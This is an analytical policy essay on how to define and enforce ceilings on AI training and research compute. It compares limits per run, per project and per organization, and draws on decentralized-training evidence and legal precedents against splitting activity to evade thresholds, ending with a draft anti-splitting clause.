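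The limit of 16 H100s for unmonitored clusters applies to memory as well as speed. A "covered chip cluster" is one that exceeds 16 H100s in either total computing capacity or total memory, which is 1,280 gigabytes. Chips count as part of the same cluster if any of the following is true:

- they are in the same place;
- the total bandwidth between the machines is more than 25 gigabits per second;
- they are "networked to perform workloads together".

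For example, three servers of eight H100s in one building are covered, but two are not. Scher and colleagues chose 25 gigabits per second because it is faster than internet connections outside data centers, so ordinary users would not form a cluster by accident.

Their estimate that 16 H100s need about a week for 10^22 FLOP and two years for 10^24 assumes 8-bit arithmetic at half the rated speed, and it is correct. An H100 performs about 1.98×10^15 8-bit operations per second, so 16 of them at half speed perform 1.58×10^16 per second and take 731 days to reach 10^24 FLOP. The table also covers ten such sites working together without any losses.

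| Hardware | Time to 10^21 FLOP | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| One site with 16 H100s | 17.5 hours | 7.3 days | 731 days |
| Ten sites with 16 H100s each | 1.8 hours | 17.5 hours | 73 days |

With the loss factor of 1.6 for ten sites, matching a centralized run of 10^24 FLOP would take somewhat longer, about 115 days, which is still much less than two years. The hardware limit therefore makes an illegal run slow only if sites cannot combine their work.

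The draft does prohibit such a combination. Ten sites training one model are networked to perform a workload together, so they form a covered cluster of 160 H100s however slow their connections are. This rule resembles the test of exchanged updates but counts chips instead of FLOP. It sets no minimum amount of computation, so three hospitals with eight H100s each would form a covered cluster as soon as they began federated learning, even for a run of 10^19 FLOP. A run like Pluralis-8B could not comply, since its organizers could hardly move hundreds of home computers into monitored facilities. It is also unclear whether the wording covers a sweep in which one program sends separate jobs to several sites.

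The memory limit also restricts decentralized training. In DiLoCo, every site must hold the whole model. If a site also stores the gradients and the two running averages that the usual optimizer keeps, all as 32-bit numbers, each parameter takes 16 bytes. A cluster at the memory limit could therefore hold at most about 80 billion parameters, slightly more than Covenant-72B has. Dividing a model into stages weakens this restriction because no site has to hold all of it. The limit would already have applied to Covenant-72B, whose participants each needed at least eight B200s. NVIDIA rates a B200 at more than twice the speed of an H100, so each site would have been a covered cluster by itself.

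None of this helps much with a ceiling on research. A single unmonitored site can reach 10^21 FLOP in less than a day. To make that take two years, the draft would have to cut its limit a thousandfold, to 0.016 H100-equivalents, about the speed of one mid-range gaming card. Governments would then have to monitor millions of ordinary computers. A ceiling on experiments has to depend on the definition of an experiment, because hardware limits can't practically go that low.

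### Restricting research on decentralized training

Some proposals would restrict the development of these methods as well as their use. Article VIII of the MIRI draft covers distributed or decentralized training methods "that would enable ASI [artificial superintelligence] development outside of monitored facilities". It also covers methods designed specifically to evade the FLOP thresholds. If the coalition's technical body prohibited such research, the parties could not fund, teach or publish it either.

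The argument is that better decentralized training methods would weaken the rest of the agreement. Scher gives decentralized training as an example of research that governments might prohibit because it endangers verification. In the draft, Scher and colleagues also suggest connecting monitored chips with slow cables, so that the chips can run existing models but not train new ones. Low-bandwidth training would undermine this measure by removing the need for fast connections.

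Barnett expects progress in distributed training to be hard to reverse. If it continues, he writes, governments could limit the memory of unmonitored clusters, as the MIRI draft already does, or lower the size threshold for monitoring. Lowering the threshold would make monitoring more intrusive, because more people own small clusters than large ones.

The main objection is that the same methods have many ordinary uses. The largest training runs already need well over 100 megawatts of power, and Kryś and colleagues expect companies to train across several data centers because it is hard to get enough electricity in one place. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* sketches a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites, though Epoch AI thinks developers will probably build bigger data centers first. Google DeepMind and Meta study these methods partly to reuse older chips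 and to keep a run going when machines fail. Federated learning lets organizations use private data without handing it over. Public money also pays for some of the work. French public research programs supported *SPICE* (2026), which presents a method where sites exchange small parts of their parameters with many neighbors, and the work used a national supercomputer.

Article VIII would protect some of this, because the draft permits research for specific applications such as medical diagnosis and restricts only methods that would make superintelligence possible outside monitored facilities. But an algorithm that keeps ten hospitals synchronized can also synchronize ten undeclared clusters. The technical body would therefore have to predict how each project is likely to be used, and a FLOP limit is supposed to make such predictions unnecessary.

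*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites Mueller's argument that AI compute is "just distributed computing", so governing it would require total control over distributed computing infrastructure, which he considers unrealistic at best. This goes too far for a rule on large runs, which still depend on expensive chips that few people own. It is more persuasive for experiments of 10^21 FLOP, which a single server can perform.

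A ban on distributed training research would also come late. Google DeepMind published DiLoCo in 2023, and Pluralis Research has released the code behind its run. Restrictions could slow further improvements, especially by companies that obey the law, but existing methods can already train a model with 480 times the compute of the hypothetical ceiling. A ceiling will need a rule for adding up compute across sites, whether or not governments restrict the research.

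## Choosing between a limit per run, per project and per organization

The rules for sweeps, checkpoints and separate sites determine which computations belong together, but a drafter still has to choose whether the limit applies to each training run, each project (all the runs a team makes to answer one question), or everything an organization computes over a period such as a month. The same number is much stricter when it covers more computation. A ceiling of 10^21 FLOP per run would not affect most university research, while 10^21 FLOP per organization per month would prevent a whole university from running a single H100 continuously.

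### A limit on each run

Under a per-run limit, every training run must stay below the ceiling, counting the compute used in any earlier training it continues from and at any other sites that exchange updates with it. The best argument for this limit is simplicity, because nobody has to decide whether two runs belong to the same piece of research.

The weakness, as in the optimizer project, is that the limit allows any number of runs. A company with 100,000 H100s working at half their rated speed performs about 1.3×10^26 FLOP in a 30-day month, enough for 128,000 legal runs of 10^21 FLOP each.

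A defender of the per-run limit can reply that 128,000 small runs don't replace one large run. If the important ideas show their value only at large scale, a company could fill its data centers with small experiments and still miss them. The strength of this reply depends on how much the benefit of new methods varies with scale.

### Ideas that prove themselves only at scale

The most direct evidence comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025). The paper measures a new method by its compute-equivalent gain, which is tenfold if the method needs 10^20 FLOP to match a result that took an old method 10^21 FLOP. An earlier estimate had put the total gain in language models between 2012 and 2023 at about 22,000-fold, and the paper investigates where that gain came from.

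They started with a small transformer and swapped its components for alternatives one at a time, measuring how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss. Most changes cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All the changes together, including the switch to transformers from LSTMs (long short-term memory networks, an older design for language models), gave a 7.9-fold gain. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7-fold, so the improvements partly overlap. Even after adding published estimates for innovations they did not test, such as better data, they could explain less than a 100-fold gain at small scale.

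Then they trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes. The transformer's advantage was 7.9-fold at an easy loss target and 29-fold at a harder one that took more compute to reach. If the trend continues, the advantage of early transformers over LSTMs would be about 350-fold at 1.3×10^22 FLOP, their figure for 2023 compute levels.

The other gain that grew with scale came from dividing compute better between model size and the amount of training text. The standard advice from 2020 led to training on too little text, partly because it was based on small models. The larger-scale Chinchilla study corrected it in 2022. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88% of the gains they can explain at 2023 compute levels, measured on a logarithmic scale, to the two changes whose benefits grew with scale.

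This supports the per-run limit, with some reservations. The largest model in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters, so the figures for 2023 are long extrapolations, and a small error in the LSTM's trend would change them a lot. The transformer also had an advantage at small scale, though a much smaller one, so a ceiling might not have hidden it. A ceiling would be worse for researchers if a method lost to its rivals in small runs but beat them in large ones. Gundlach and colleagues raise this possibility, and a team that could never exceed the ceiling would probably abandon such a method.

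Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, draw on the same research to estimate algorithmic progress at 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier. Over five years, those rates would compound to about 8-fold for small runs and 98-fold for the largest.

They also show what this could mean when compute stops growing. The usual model of capability is C = A × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. As an extreme alternative, they consider

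C = min(A, T) × T

where better algorithms help only as long as there is enough compute to exploit them. If T is 10 (in arbitrary units), raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising it further to 20 adds nothing. Under a per-run ceiling, research of this kind would eventually stall however many runs a company made.

But Cunningham and colleagues point out another possible explanation for the pattern. Researchers may have found methods that suit large scale because companies were building ever larger models and had little reason to look for anything else. In that case, a ceiling would lead researchers to look for methods that work well in small runs, and they might find them. The historical record doesn't show which explanation is right, because compute grew throughout the period. A per-run limit would therefore slow research somewhat, but probably by less than the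 extrapolations suggest.

### What 36 innovations show about the choice of unit

Barnett's 2025 study is the main attempt to estimate how much research a compute cap would have prevented. He listed 36 pre-training innovations used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, or in their predecessors. For each one, he estimated the compute used to train every model in the original paper and added up the results. He also recorded the speed of the hardware.

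Nine of the innovations took a negligible amount of compute. These were mostly more efficient ways of doing the same mathematics, which researchers can check in a few training steps, although some needed hundreds of fast chips for a short time. No FLOP limit would stop them, whether it applied per run, per project or per organization. Among the rest, compute per paper grew 2.53-fold a year (95% confidence interval 1.86 to 3.38), and hardware speed grew 2.14-fold. Compute per dollar improved only about 1.3-fold a year, so researchers were also spending more.

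Barnett then asked how many innovations would have stayed within various caps. About half used no more FLOP than training GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, and about half used hardware no faster than eight H100s. He concluded that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically unless they are very tight.

The study uses three units. The data are totals per paper, which is close to a project. The main chart's caption is about how many techniques researchers could still have discovered if regulators had limited training runs to a given size, which is a per-run limit. The policy Barnett describes is a budget for each actor, such as a researcher or developer, over a period of time. His example is 10^21 FLOP per month.

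A true per-run limit would have blocked fewer innovations than the chart shows, because a paper's largest run is only part of its total compute. Barnett doesn't give the size of each paper's largest run, but his list can be used to estimate how much the difference could matter. The table is based on a limit of 10^21 FLOP per run and the assumption that the largest run took the same share of the total in every paper.

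| Largest run as a share of the paper's total | Largest paper total that passes (FLOP) | Innovations that pass, out of 36 |
|---|---|---|
| all of it | 10^21 | 18 |
| one half | 2×10^21 | 21 |
| one third | 3×10^21 | 23 |
| one tenth | 10^22 | 24 |
| one hundredth | 10^23 | 29 |

The true share is probably between a half and a tenth for most papers, which would leave about two-thirds of the innovations legal. It could be much smaller for studies of how performance changes with scale, such as Chinchilla at 1.05×10^23 FLOP, because they train many models of different sizes.

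Other features of the data make a cap look weaker than it would be. Barnett counted only published experiments, which leaves out failed attempts and much of the later work to confirm an idea at scale. He also left out the research that each paper built on and everything the closed companies did. However, he expects researchers under a cap to adapt by running smaller experiments and stopping weak ones earlier.

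The date of an innovation matters even more. All eight innovations from 2024 took more than 10^21 FLOP, and seven took at least 6.6×10^22. Barnett calculates that if the trends continue, the median for innovations that use a meaningful amount of compute will be about 10^24 FLOP by 2028. The finding that half of the innovations would survive the cap is based on a decade of past research, so a cap at the same level today would affect a larger share of current work.

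### A limit on each project

A per-project limit covers everything a team computes to answer one question, including the sweep, the comparison runs, failed runs and perhaps the tests. It fits the way researchers plan and report their work. It limits the number and size of experiments together, so a team can test many ideas at a small size or a few at a large one. It also caps each run, because no run can use more compute than its project is allowed.

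A limit per project requires someone to judge where a project ends. DeepSeek itself developed five of the innovations on Barnett's list, published them all in 2024, and used them all in DeepSeek-V3. Barnett estimates that the largest took 1.74×10^23 FLOP and the five together took about 5.4×10^23. A regulator could treat them as five projects, because each improved a different part of training, or as one project to build a better model. Counted as one project, they would use about three times as much compute as the largest does alone.

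Projects also overlap between organizations. The original research on fill-in-the-middle training, which teaches a model to fill a gap in a text, took 6.55×10^22 FLOP. DeepSeek later used another 8.64×10^22 FLOP to check that the technique worked for its own models. Counting these together would be unfair to DeepSeek, which had no control over the earlier study. But if one company had done both, it would be hard to argue that the check was a separate project.

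The choice of boundary matters little for most projects, because they are far from the limit. On Barnett's list, only 10 of the 36 innovations took between 10^20 and 10^22 FLOP, within a factor of ten of a 10^21 ceiling on either side. For the other 26, redrawing the boundary would change whether they exceed the ceiling only if it changed their total compute more than tenfold. An authority could ask any team expecting to use more than, say, a tenth of the limit for a short declaration of its research question and planned runs, then concentrate on the cases near the limit.

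A per-project limit doesn't restrict the number of projects, so a company with 500 research teams can do 500 times as much research as a company with one. The teams can also combine their results. For example, ten projects could each test one part of a new training method without any of them exceeding the limit. Restricting the total amount of research therefore requires a limit per organization.

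### A limit on each organization over time

With a limit per organization, the authority adds up everything the organization computes during a set period, so nobody has to decide what counts as one experiment. Splitting an experiment into pieces doesn't avoid the limit, because every piece draws on the same budget. Barnett suggests that governments could enforce such budgets by allocating time on central cloud computers, or with on-chip mechanisms that count operations.

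Barnett's example budget of 10^21 FLOP per month is very strict. One H100 at full speed performs about 2.6×10^21 FLOP in 30 days, so it would use up the budget in less than twelve days. The hardware cap that Barnett gives as an example in the same paper would let an actor own five H100s, which can perform 1.3×10^22 FLOP in a month, 13 times the budget.

At this rate, an organization would need almost nine years to repeat the Chinchilla study and 32 years to repeat the largest project on the list. It could repeat the research behind the original transformer, which took 4×10^19 FLOP, 25 times in a month.

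An organization-wide limit also caps work that nobody wants to restrict. Hospitals that train models to read scans, weather services and banks would all draw on their compute budgets. If inference counts, so do chatbots that serve customers and AI agents that write ordinary software. Leaving inference out creates a gap that is growing quickly. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's statement from July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Exempting harmless work would solve part of this, but someone would then have to judge what a computation is for, which is the kind of judgment the limit was supposed to avoid.

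A limit per organization restricts large organizations most. If a university with 200 research groups had a single budget of 10^21 FLOP per month, each group's equal share would be 5×10^18 FLOP, or about 84 minutes on one H100 at full speed. Giving each group its own budget is fairer, but it gives companies a reason to split into many small groups. An allowance per researcher would avoid that, although companies might then hire people mainly for their allowances.

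#### Subsidiaries and partnerships

If every legal entity has its own budget, a company can register 50 subsidiaries and do 50 times as much research. Giving one budget to all entities under common control would prevent this, but it wouldn't cover a start-up that gets all its chips from a large company with a minority stake in it.

A limit per organization needs a rule for counting joint runs. If each partner counts only its own share, ten companies with monthly budgets of 10^21 FLOP each can train one model with 10^22 FLOP. If each partner counts the whole run, nobody can use a partnership to exceed the limit. But two laboratories that split a run of 6×10^20 FLOP equally would then each lose 60% of their monthly budget, although each used only 30%. Counting by share is the better rule for an organization's budget if a separate limit caps the size of the joint run.

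Compute on rented machines should count towards the customer's limit, since the cloud company doesn't choose the experiment. Otherwise customers would quickly use up the cloud company's limit.

#### Reset dates

A budget that resets on the first of each month allows twice the intended amount around that date. A server with eight H100s at half speed needs about three days to perform 10^21 FLOP, so a team with that monthly budget could use January's in the last three days of the month and February's in the next three. A rolling window prevents this by always counting the previous 30 days.

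The length of the window matters too. A limit of 1.2×10^22 FLOP per year allows the same total as 10^21 per month, but an organization could use the whole year's allowance on one run. A short window limits the size of a run better, but it suits research badly, since teams may compute very little for two months while they prepare an experiment and then need a great deal for a week.

A budget that resets can't by itself stop a model from growing over several periods, because a team can continue training from a checkpoint after each reset. An organization's budget only slows such a run unless it is combined with a count of the compute used across the model's lineage.

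Barnett also mentions resetting the budget after an audit confirms that the organization did nothing prohibited. This would reward good records, but an organization could lose weeks of work if the auditors were busy.

### Limiting the share of compute used for research

Several proposals from 2026 restrict how companies divide their compute instead of setting a fixed FLOP limit. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) outlines four options and was written for the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes scenarios of AI development. The simplest option is a temporary pause, in which companies could use their compute only to serve customers. A second option sets minimum shares of compute, such as 70% for serving customers and 25% for transparent safety research.

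That leaves at most 5% for everything else, including training new models. Outside auditors with access to the companies would check the shares, and the government would adjust them based on how fast capabilities were growing. The authors call the ideas tentative and say they worked on them for less than a week.

Under the safety share, auditors would check that the company publishes all the code and results, with limited exceptions. They would not have to decide whether a project really is safety research, which is very difficult under an exemption. A company has little reason to hide capability research in a category where its competitors can read the work. The drawback is that any capability research done under the share would be available to everyone.

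The remaining two options limit something other than compute. One limits the capability of the models companies may use to automate AI research, perhaps by allowing only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. The other caps each company's overall risk, as estimated by independent assessors.

IFP's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* proposes a related but conditional approach. Regulators would first identify which kinds of automated research pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. They would wait until a company crossed a threshold before encouraging it to move compute and staff to serving customers or to making further research safer.

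A limit set as a share of compute is much looser than a ceiling on experiments. For the company with 100,000 H100s, a 5% share is about 6.4×10^24 FLOP per month, enough for two training runs the size of DeepSeek-V3's or 6,400 experiments of 10^21 FLOP.

They also loosen over time. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models AI development with the equation

speed of progress = φ(F) × (x × K)^ε

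where K is the total compute, x is the share used for capability research, and φ(F) is how much the current models help with research. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and sets ε to 1/2, so that quadrupling research compute only doubles the speed. The table starts from a 5% share and ignores any further help from better models.

| Months | Total compute | Speed of progress at a fixed 5% share | Share that would keep research compute constant |
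|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 5% |
| 6 | 2 | 1.4 | 2.5% |
| 12 | 4 | 2 | 1.25% |
| 24 | 16 | 4 | 0.31% |

A regulator who wanted to hold research steady would have to halve the share every six months. A FLOP budget stays the same until someone changes it, which may be safer when governments act slowly.

Under the same assumption about ε, cutting the share of compute used for research slows research less than proportionally. In Gan's model, a company at full speed uses 50% of its compute for capability research. Cutting that to 5% reduces research compute tenfold, but speed falls only to about 32% of its original level. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues similarly that because each step in capability takes a multiple of the compute the last one did, American companies could give up a large part of their compute and lose less ground to China than one might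 expect.

Gan's scenario weakens the objection that an organization-wide limit in one country would give the lead to another. In it, a country that starts six months ahead of a rival going at full speed keeps its lead as long as it puts at least 0.86% of its compute into capability research. Gan describes these figures as illustrations, and the result depends heavily on the assumption that most of the rival's progress comes from copying the leader.

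Growing compute causes another problem, which a FLOP budget doesn't solve. If two countries agree to pause but keep installing chips, the rival in Gan's model could secretly catch up with the paused leader in 12 months at the start of the agreement, but in only 5.7 months two years later. While chip stocks keep growing, a limit on how organizations use them gives other countries less and less time to react to a violation.

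### Company-wide triggers in existing law

Existing laws measure the size of a whole company to decide who has duties, but none caps the company's research. California's SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, for developers that cross its compute threshold and had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. That figure includes the revenue of affiliates, meaning companies under common control.

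The cost threshold that New York dropped from its RAISE Act was closer to a compute budget. It covered a developer's total spending on compute to train its frontier models, and that total never reset.

OpenAI's *a blueprint for a federal framework* asks Congress to base a national law on the requirements shared by SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. The EU AI Act's compute thresholds apply to one model at a time, so it has no comparable trigger for general-purpose models.

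A ceiling could borrow California's treatment of affiliates, but revenue would be a poor measure, because a well-funded laboratory with no product can do a lot of research while earning nothing. A ban also has to count compute as the organization uses it, because looking back at the previous year works only for duties that a company can take on later.

### The three limits applied to a university group, a start-up and a frontier company

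The table applies a limit of 10^21 FLOP per run, per project and per organization. It assumes that chips work at half their rated speed, a month has 30 days, and every project starts and finishes within the month. The number of projects is a guess. The percentages compare the compute each limit allows with what the hardware could do.

| | University group | Start-up | Frontier company |
|---|---|---|---|
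| H100s | 8 | 256 | 100,000 |
| Projects in a month | 2 | 10 | 500 |
| Compute available in a month (FLOP) | 1.0×10^22 | 3.3×10^23 | 1.3×10^26 |
| Allowed under a limit per run | all of it, in about 10 full-size runs | all of it, in about 330 runs | all of it, in about 128,000 runs |
| Allowed under a limit per project | 2×10^21 (20%) | 10^22 (3%) | 5×10^23 (0.4%) |
| Allowed under a limit per organization per month | 10^21 (10%) | 10^21 (0.3%) | 10^21 (0.0008%) |

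The per-run limit would leave every chip available for small experiments. It would hardly affect the university group, but the frontier company would lose its large runs, which may matter more to it than its other runs. If the evidence that important methods depend on scale holds up, this limit would have more effect than the table shows.

Under the per-project limit, the frontier company could still do 250 times as much research as the university group, but with only a tiny part of its hardware. Barnett's list suggests that academics would lose less than companies. Six of its seven academic innovations took 10^21 FLOP or less, compared with 12 of the 29 from industry.

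The monthly budget is the same for the start-up and the frontier company, which is hard to justify when one may have 20 employees and the other thousands. It would also end nearly all research at both. A higher budget would be more realistic for the companies, but any budget that allowed a frontier company to do a meaningful amount of research would not constrain the university. With a budget of 5×10^23 FLOP per month, the start-up could run its chips continuously without reaching the limit.

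A single budget can't fit runs, projects and organizations, so the project is the best unit for the main limit. A per-run limit should stay as a second check, because it is simple and catches a large run even when the parties disagree about which project it belongs to. Organization totals would be more useful as information than as a limit. For example, if a company reports 500 projects in a month, most of them just under 10^21 FLOP, inspectors have good reason to ask which ones belong together.

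## Writing a rule against splitting an experiment to stay under the limit

If the main limit applies to a project, a team that is over it can present one project as two. People can get under any numerical limit by dividing something up, and regulators of nuclear tests, cash deposits, roads and factories have dealt with this problem for decades. They use aggregation rules, which specify when separate pieces count together. Some add up everything within a fixed area and period. Others depend on whether the pieces are related, or penalize deliberate splitting.

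### Fixed windows of place and time

Scher and colleagues cite the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty as a precedent for numerical caps. In it, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to conduct underground nuclear tests above 150 kilotons. The treaty resembles a per-run ceiling because it limits the size of each test but not the number, so it needed a definition of one test.

The treaty's 1990 Protocol defines a test as either a single explosion at a test site, or two or more explosions there within a circle two kilometers across and within a total of 0.1 second. The yield of a test is the combined yield of its explosions.

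A companion treaty, *Underground Nuclear Explosions for Peaceful Purposes* (1976), covers civilian uses such as digging canals, where engineers might set off a row of charges. It defines a "group explosion" much more widely. Each explosion must come within five seconds of the one before, and all the sites must be connected by straight lines of no more than 40 kilometers each. Ten explosions could therefore span 360 kilometers and 45 seconds and still count as one group. A group may exceed 150 kilotons only if the other side can identify and measure each explosion in it, and it may never exceed 1,500 kilotons. The table shows how the two definitions treat a pair of 100-kiloton explosions one kilometer apart.

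| Time between the explosions | At a test site (Threshold Test Ban Treaty) | Elsewhere (1976 treaty) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 seconds | one test of 200 kilotons, banned | one group of 200 kilotons, legal only if each explosion can be measured |
| 1 second | two tests of 100 kilotons, legal | one group of 200 kilotons, legal only if each explosion can be measured |
| 10 seconds | two tests of 100 kilotons, legal | two explosions of 100 kilotons, legal |

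The 1976 treaty adds yields together mainly where nobody can measure them separately, and the 0.1-second window probably has a similar explanation. An inspector can usually measure each training run separately, so a rule based on the same principle would almost never add two runs together, which limits the precedent's usefulness for computing.

The 1976 treaty offers two ideas worth copying. It treats every underground explosion outside a test site as peaceful, so location determines which treaty applies and nobody has to argue about purpose. It also set up a joint commission to discuss cases that either side considers ambiguous.

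The *Aggregation* section of the US Code of Federal Regulations requires a bank to treat several cash transactions as one if it knows that they are by or for the same person and total more than $10,000 in or out during one business day. Transactions at all of the bank's domestic branches count together, and a weekend deposit counts towards the next business day.

A bank's knowledge can matter as much as the customer's actions. *Currency Transaction Reporting Aggregation*, from the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, describes a customer who sent cash through two agents of the same money-transfer company on one day. Neither agent knew about the other's transaction, but the company knew about both, and under the regulation the company's knowledge triggers the report. A cloud provider that rents chips to one team through two resellers would be in much the same position.

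Any rule that adds up activity within a time window can be evaded by splitting the activity between two windows. Under a $10,000 daily reporting threshold, for example, someone who deposits $9,900 on Monday and $9,900 on Tuesday has moved $19,800 without triggering a report.

### Tests of relatedness

European Union law requires an environmental assessment before governments approve projects likely to have significant effects, and many of the thresholds for assessment depend on project size. Ireland had set some of its thresholds by the size of each project alone. In Case C-392/96, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled that splitting projects must not defeat the purpose of the law. The court reasoned that if authorities ignore cumulative effects, every project of a certain type may escape assessment even though the projects have significant effects together.

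Madrid later rebuilt its M-30 ring road in phases. Each phase was below the threshold, but the whole scheme was well above it, according to slides by JASPERS (2016), a European advisory service for infrastructure projects. In *Ecologistas en Acción-CODA v Ayuntamiento de Madrid* (2008), the CJEU left the Spanish court to decide whether the phases belonged together, based on how close and similar they were and how they interacted.

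Another case concerned a power line between Austria and Italy. The Austrian province of Carinthia decided that the line needed no assessment because the part in Austria was shorter than the 15-kilometer threshold. The CJEU (2009) held that a project is not exempt from the law merely because it crosses a border and the law has no express provision for that. A compute ceiling would need the same principle for a run spread across several countries.

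The US Clean Air Act requires a large factory to get a permit before making a change that would raise its emissions significantly, which for sulfur dioxide means by 40 tons a year. An owner could otherwise avoid the permit by splitting a 90-ton expansion into three 30-ton changes, so the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) adds together changes that are "substantially related". Under its 2009 interpretation, reaffirmed in 2018, the changes must depend on each other technically or economically, or one must lose much of its benefit without the other. It isn't enough that they happen at the same plant around the same time or serve the plant's general business. The EPA also presumes that changes three or more years apart are unrelated, although evidence can overturn this presumption.

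The EPA's test is the most useful precedent for research projects because it replaces the question "are these related?" with one an engineer can answer. It also helps with the five innovations that DeepSeek developed and then combined in DeepSeek-V3. They all served the general aim of building a better model, but that wouldn't make them one project under the test. If each one improved a model that lacked the other four, they were five projects.

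US rules on reporting large cash payments use both a time window and a test of what the business knows to decide which payments are related. A car dealer, for example, has to report payments for "two or more related transactions" together, according to the Code of Federal Regulations (2013). Payments from the same buyer within 24 hours are automatically related. Payments over a longer period are related if the dealer knows, or has reason to know, that they belong to a connected series.

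### Tests of intent

A one-day window is easy to avoid, so US law also makes it a crime to avoid it deliberately. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Structuring* explains that Congress created the offence of structuring in 1986 because drug dealers were breaking up large sums of cash and several federal appeal courts had not treated this as a crime. *Appendix G*, by the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council, a body of US bank regulators, quotes the definition. It covers cash transactions of any amount, at any number of banks, on any number of days, if the purpose is to evade the reporting requirement. *Structured transactions*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, also forbids helping someone else to structure transactions.

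The hard part of enforcing such a rule is proving purpose. In 1988 Waldemar Ratzlaf owed a Nevada casino $160,000. He brought $100,000 in cash, learned that the casino would have to report it, and instead bought cashier's checks for less than $10,000 each from a series of banks. He admitted that he wanted to avoid the reports, but the U.S. Supreme Court overturned his conviction in *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994) because the government had not proved that he knew splitting the payment this way was illegal. Congress removed that requirement the same year, and prosecutors now have to prove only that the person meant to evade the reports, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Sample Instruction*.

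The justices had worried about innocent people, such as a shop owner who deposits $9,500 twice a week to reduce her chance of a tax audit. They also mentioned people who keep deposits small because they fear that a bank's report might attract burglars.

Their concern was justified. *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017), an audit by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, later found that the IRS had enforced the law mainly against people whose money was legal. Such people made up 91% of the 278 sampled investigations in which auditors could trace the money, according to the Institute for Justice's *Treasury Inspector General* (2017). The institute campaigns against such seizures, but it was quoting the audit. The IRS had already changed its policy in October 2014, and since then it has not pursued seizures in cases that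 involve only legal money, except in exceptional circumstances.

Scher and colleagues include a test of intent for hardware. Article V of their draft forbids governments from breaking up or reassigning chips to evade the rule on monitored facilities, and forbids anyone from rotating unmonitored chips among sites to defeat monitoring. Articles II to IV contain no similar clause for training runs.

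| Kind of rule | Examples | Certainty for the people it covers | What they argue about | What an enforcer must prove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed window | nuclear treaties, daily cash totals | high | very little | times, places and amounts |
| Relatedness | European assessments, US air permits | low for anyone near the limit | whether one piece depends on another | technical and financial links |
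| Intent | structuring | high for anyone who never plans around the limit | why someone split the work | purpose, usually from a pattern or a written plan |

### Where computing differs

A nuclear explosion is one physical event that happens at a definite place, ends by itself, and makes a signal that distant instruments can record. A research program has none of these features. Each result suggests the next run, so the team may never reach an obvious stopping point. If a compute rule copied the 1976 treaty by linking runs separated by short gaps, a laboratory whose chips are never idle for long would count as running one experiment for years.

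Location is almost useless for deciding which runs belong to the same experiment, since a team can rent chips in three countries in an afternoon. Timing is a better guide, but a research team can wait more easily than someone who needs to pay a debt by Friday. Suppose a team divides the full sweep of 64 settings into four sweeps of 8×10^20 FLOP each. Under a one-day window, like a bank's, it could run all four in four days. A 30-day window would stretch the work to about three months, but a patient team would still get the same results.

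Harm also adds up differently for experiments than for roads. Three stretches of new road put more traffic through a city whether or not anyone planned them together, but experiments add up through what people learn from them, which an inspector can't observe. However, training software records the checkpoints, data and settings that each run used. Those records could make it easier to tell whether experiments are related than whether roads are, as long as no one has falsified them.

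Intent needs the most care when adapting the bank-reporting law to compute. A depositor who keeps deposits below $10,000 to avoid a report breaks the law, but a team that designs its experiment to stay below 10^21 FLOP may be doing what the ceiling is meant to encourage. A team that cuts its sweep from 64 settings to 16 has complied, while one that runs all 64 in four installments and calls them separate projects has evaded the rule. Both teams wanted to stay under the limit, so the rule can't prohibit that intent alone. It must prohibit dividing an experiment while still doing all of it.

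### A draft clause

The rule below combines the three kinds. It relies mainly on relatedness, uses a time window to decide who has to prove it, and uses intent to cover the remaining cases.

1. **One question.** An experiment is all the computation that an organization uses to answer one research question. If several organizations divide the work among them, their computation counts together.
2. **Presumption.** Runs that test the same method for the same organization within any 180-day period belong to one experiment, unless the organization shows that each would have been worth doing without the others. For runs further apart, the authority must show that they answer one question.
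3. **Inherited computation.** The total includes every run since this rule took effect that supplied the experiment with parameters, updates or generated data, whoever carried it out. It also includes every trial that the organization ran to choose the settings. Each run counts once.
4. **Ordinary sharing.** Using the same software does not join two experiments. Neither does using findings or data that an unconnected group has published.
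5. **Splitting.** Nobody may divide an experiment, delay part of it or give part of it to others in order to keep a total under the ceiling. Doing less computation is not splitting.

The third clause stands in for the more detailed tests on sweeps, checkpoints and joint runs. Models that predate the rule would keep their separate, lower limit.

The 180-day period is a guess. It should be longer than the usual gap between a team's related experiments, but a period as long as the EPA's three years would put much of a small laboratory's work under suspicion. Because the window is rolling, there is no reset date to exploit, and the presumption stops covering an old run unless that run supplied something to the new one.

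The presumption puts the burden of proof on the organization because it has the plans, budgets and messages that show why it made each run. This will sometimes be unfair to groups with poor records. A small office that gives binding answers in advance, with a role like that of the joint commission in the nuclear treaty, would reduce this unfairness and the number of disputes after a team has used the chips.

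The splitting clause should follow the US law against structuring bank deposits, as Congress amended it. An enforcer would have to prove that a team split its experiment to stay under the ceiling, but not that the team knew the clause existed. A pattern of totals just under the ceiling shouldn't be enough to prove that purpose. The FFIEC tells banks not to assume structuring when a customer deposits $9,900 on Monday and again on Wednesday, but to look further into the account. An enforcer should likewise look further into two runs of 9.9×10^20 FLOP in one week before concluding that the team split an experiment.

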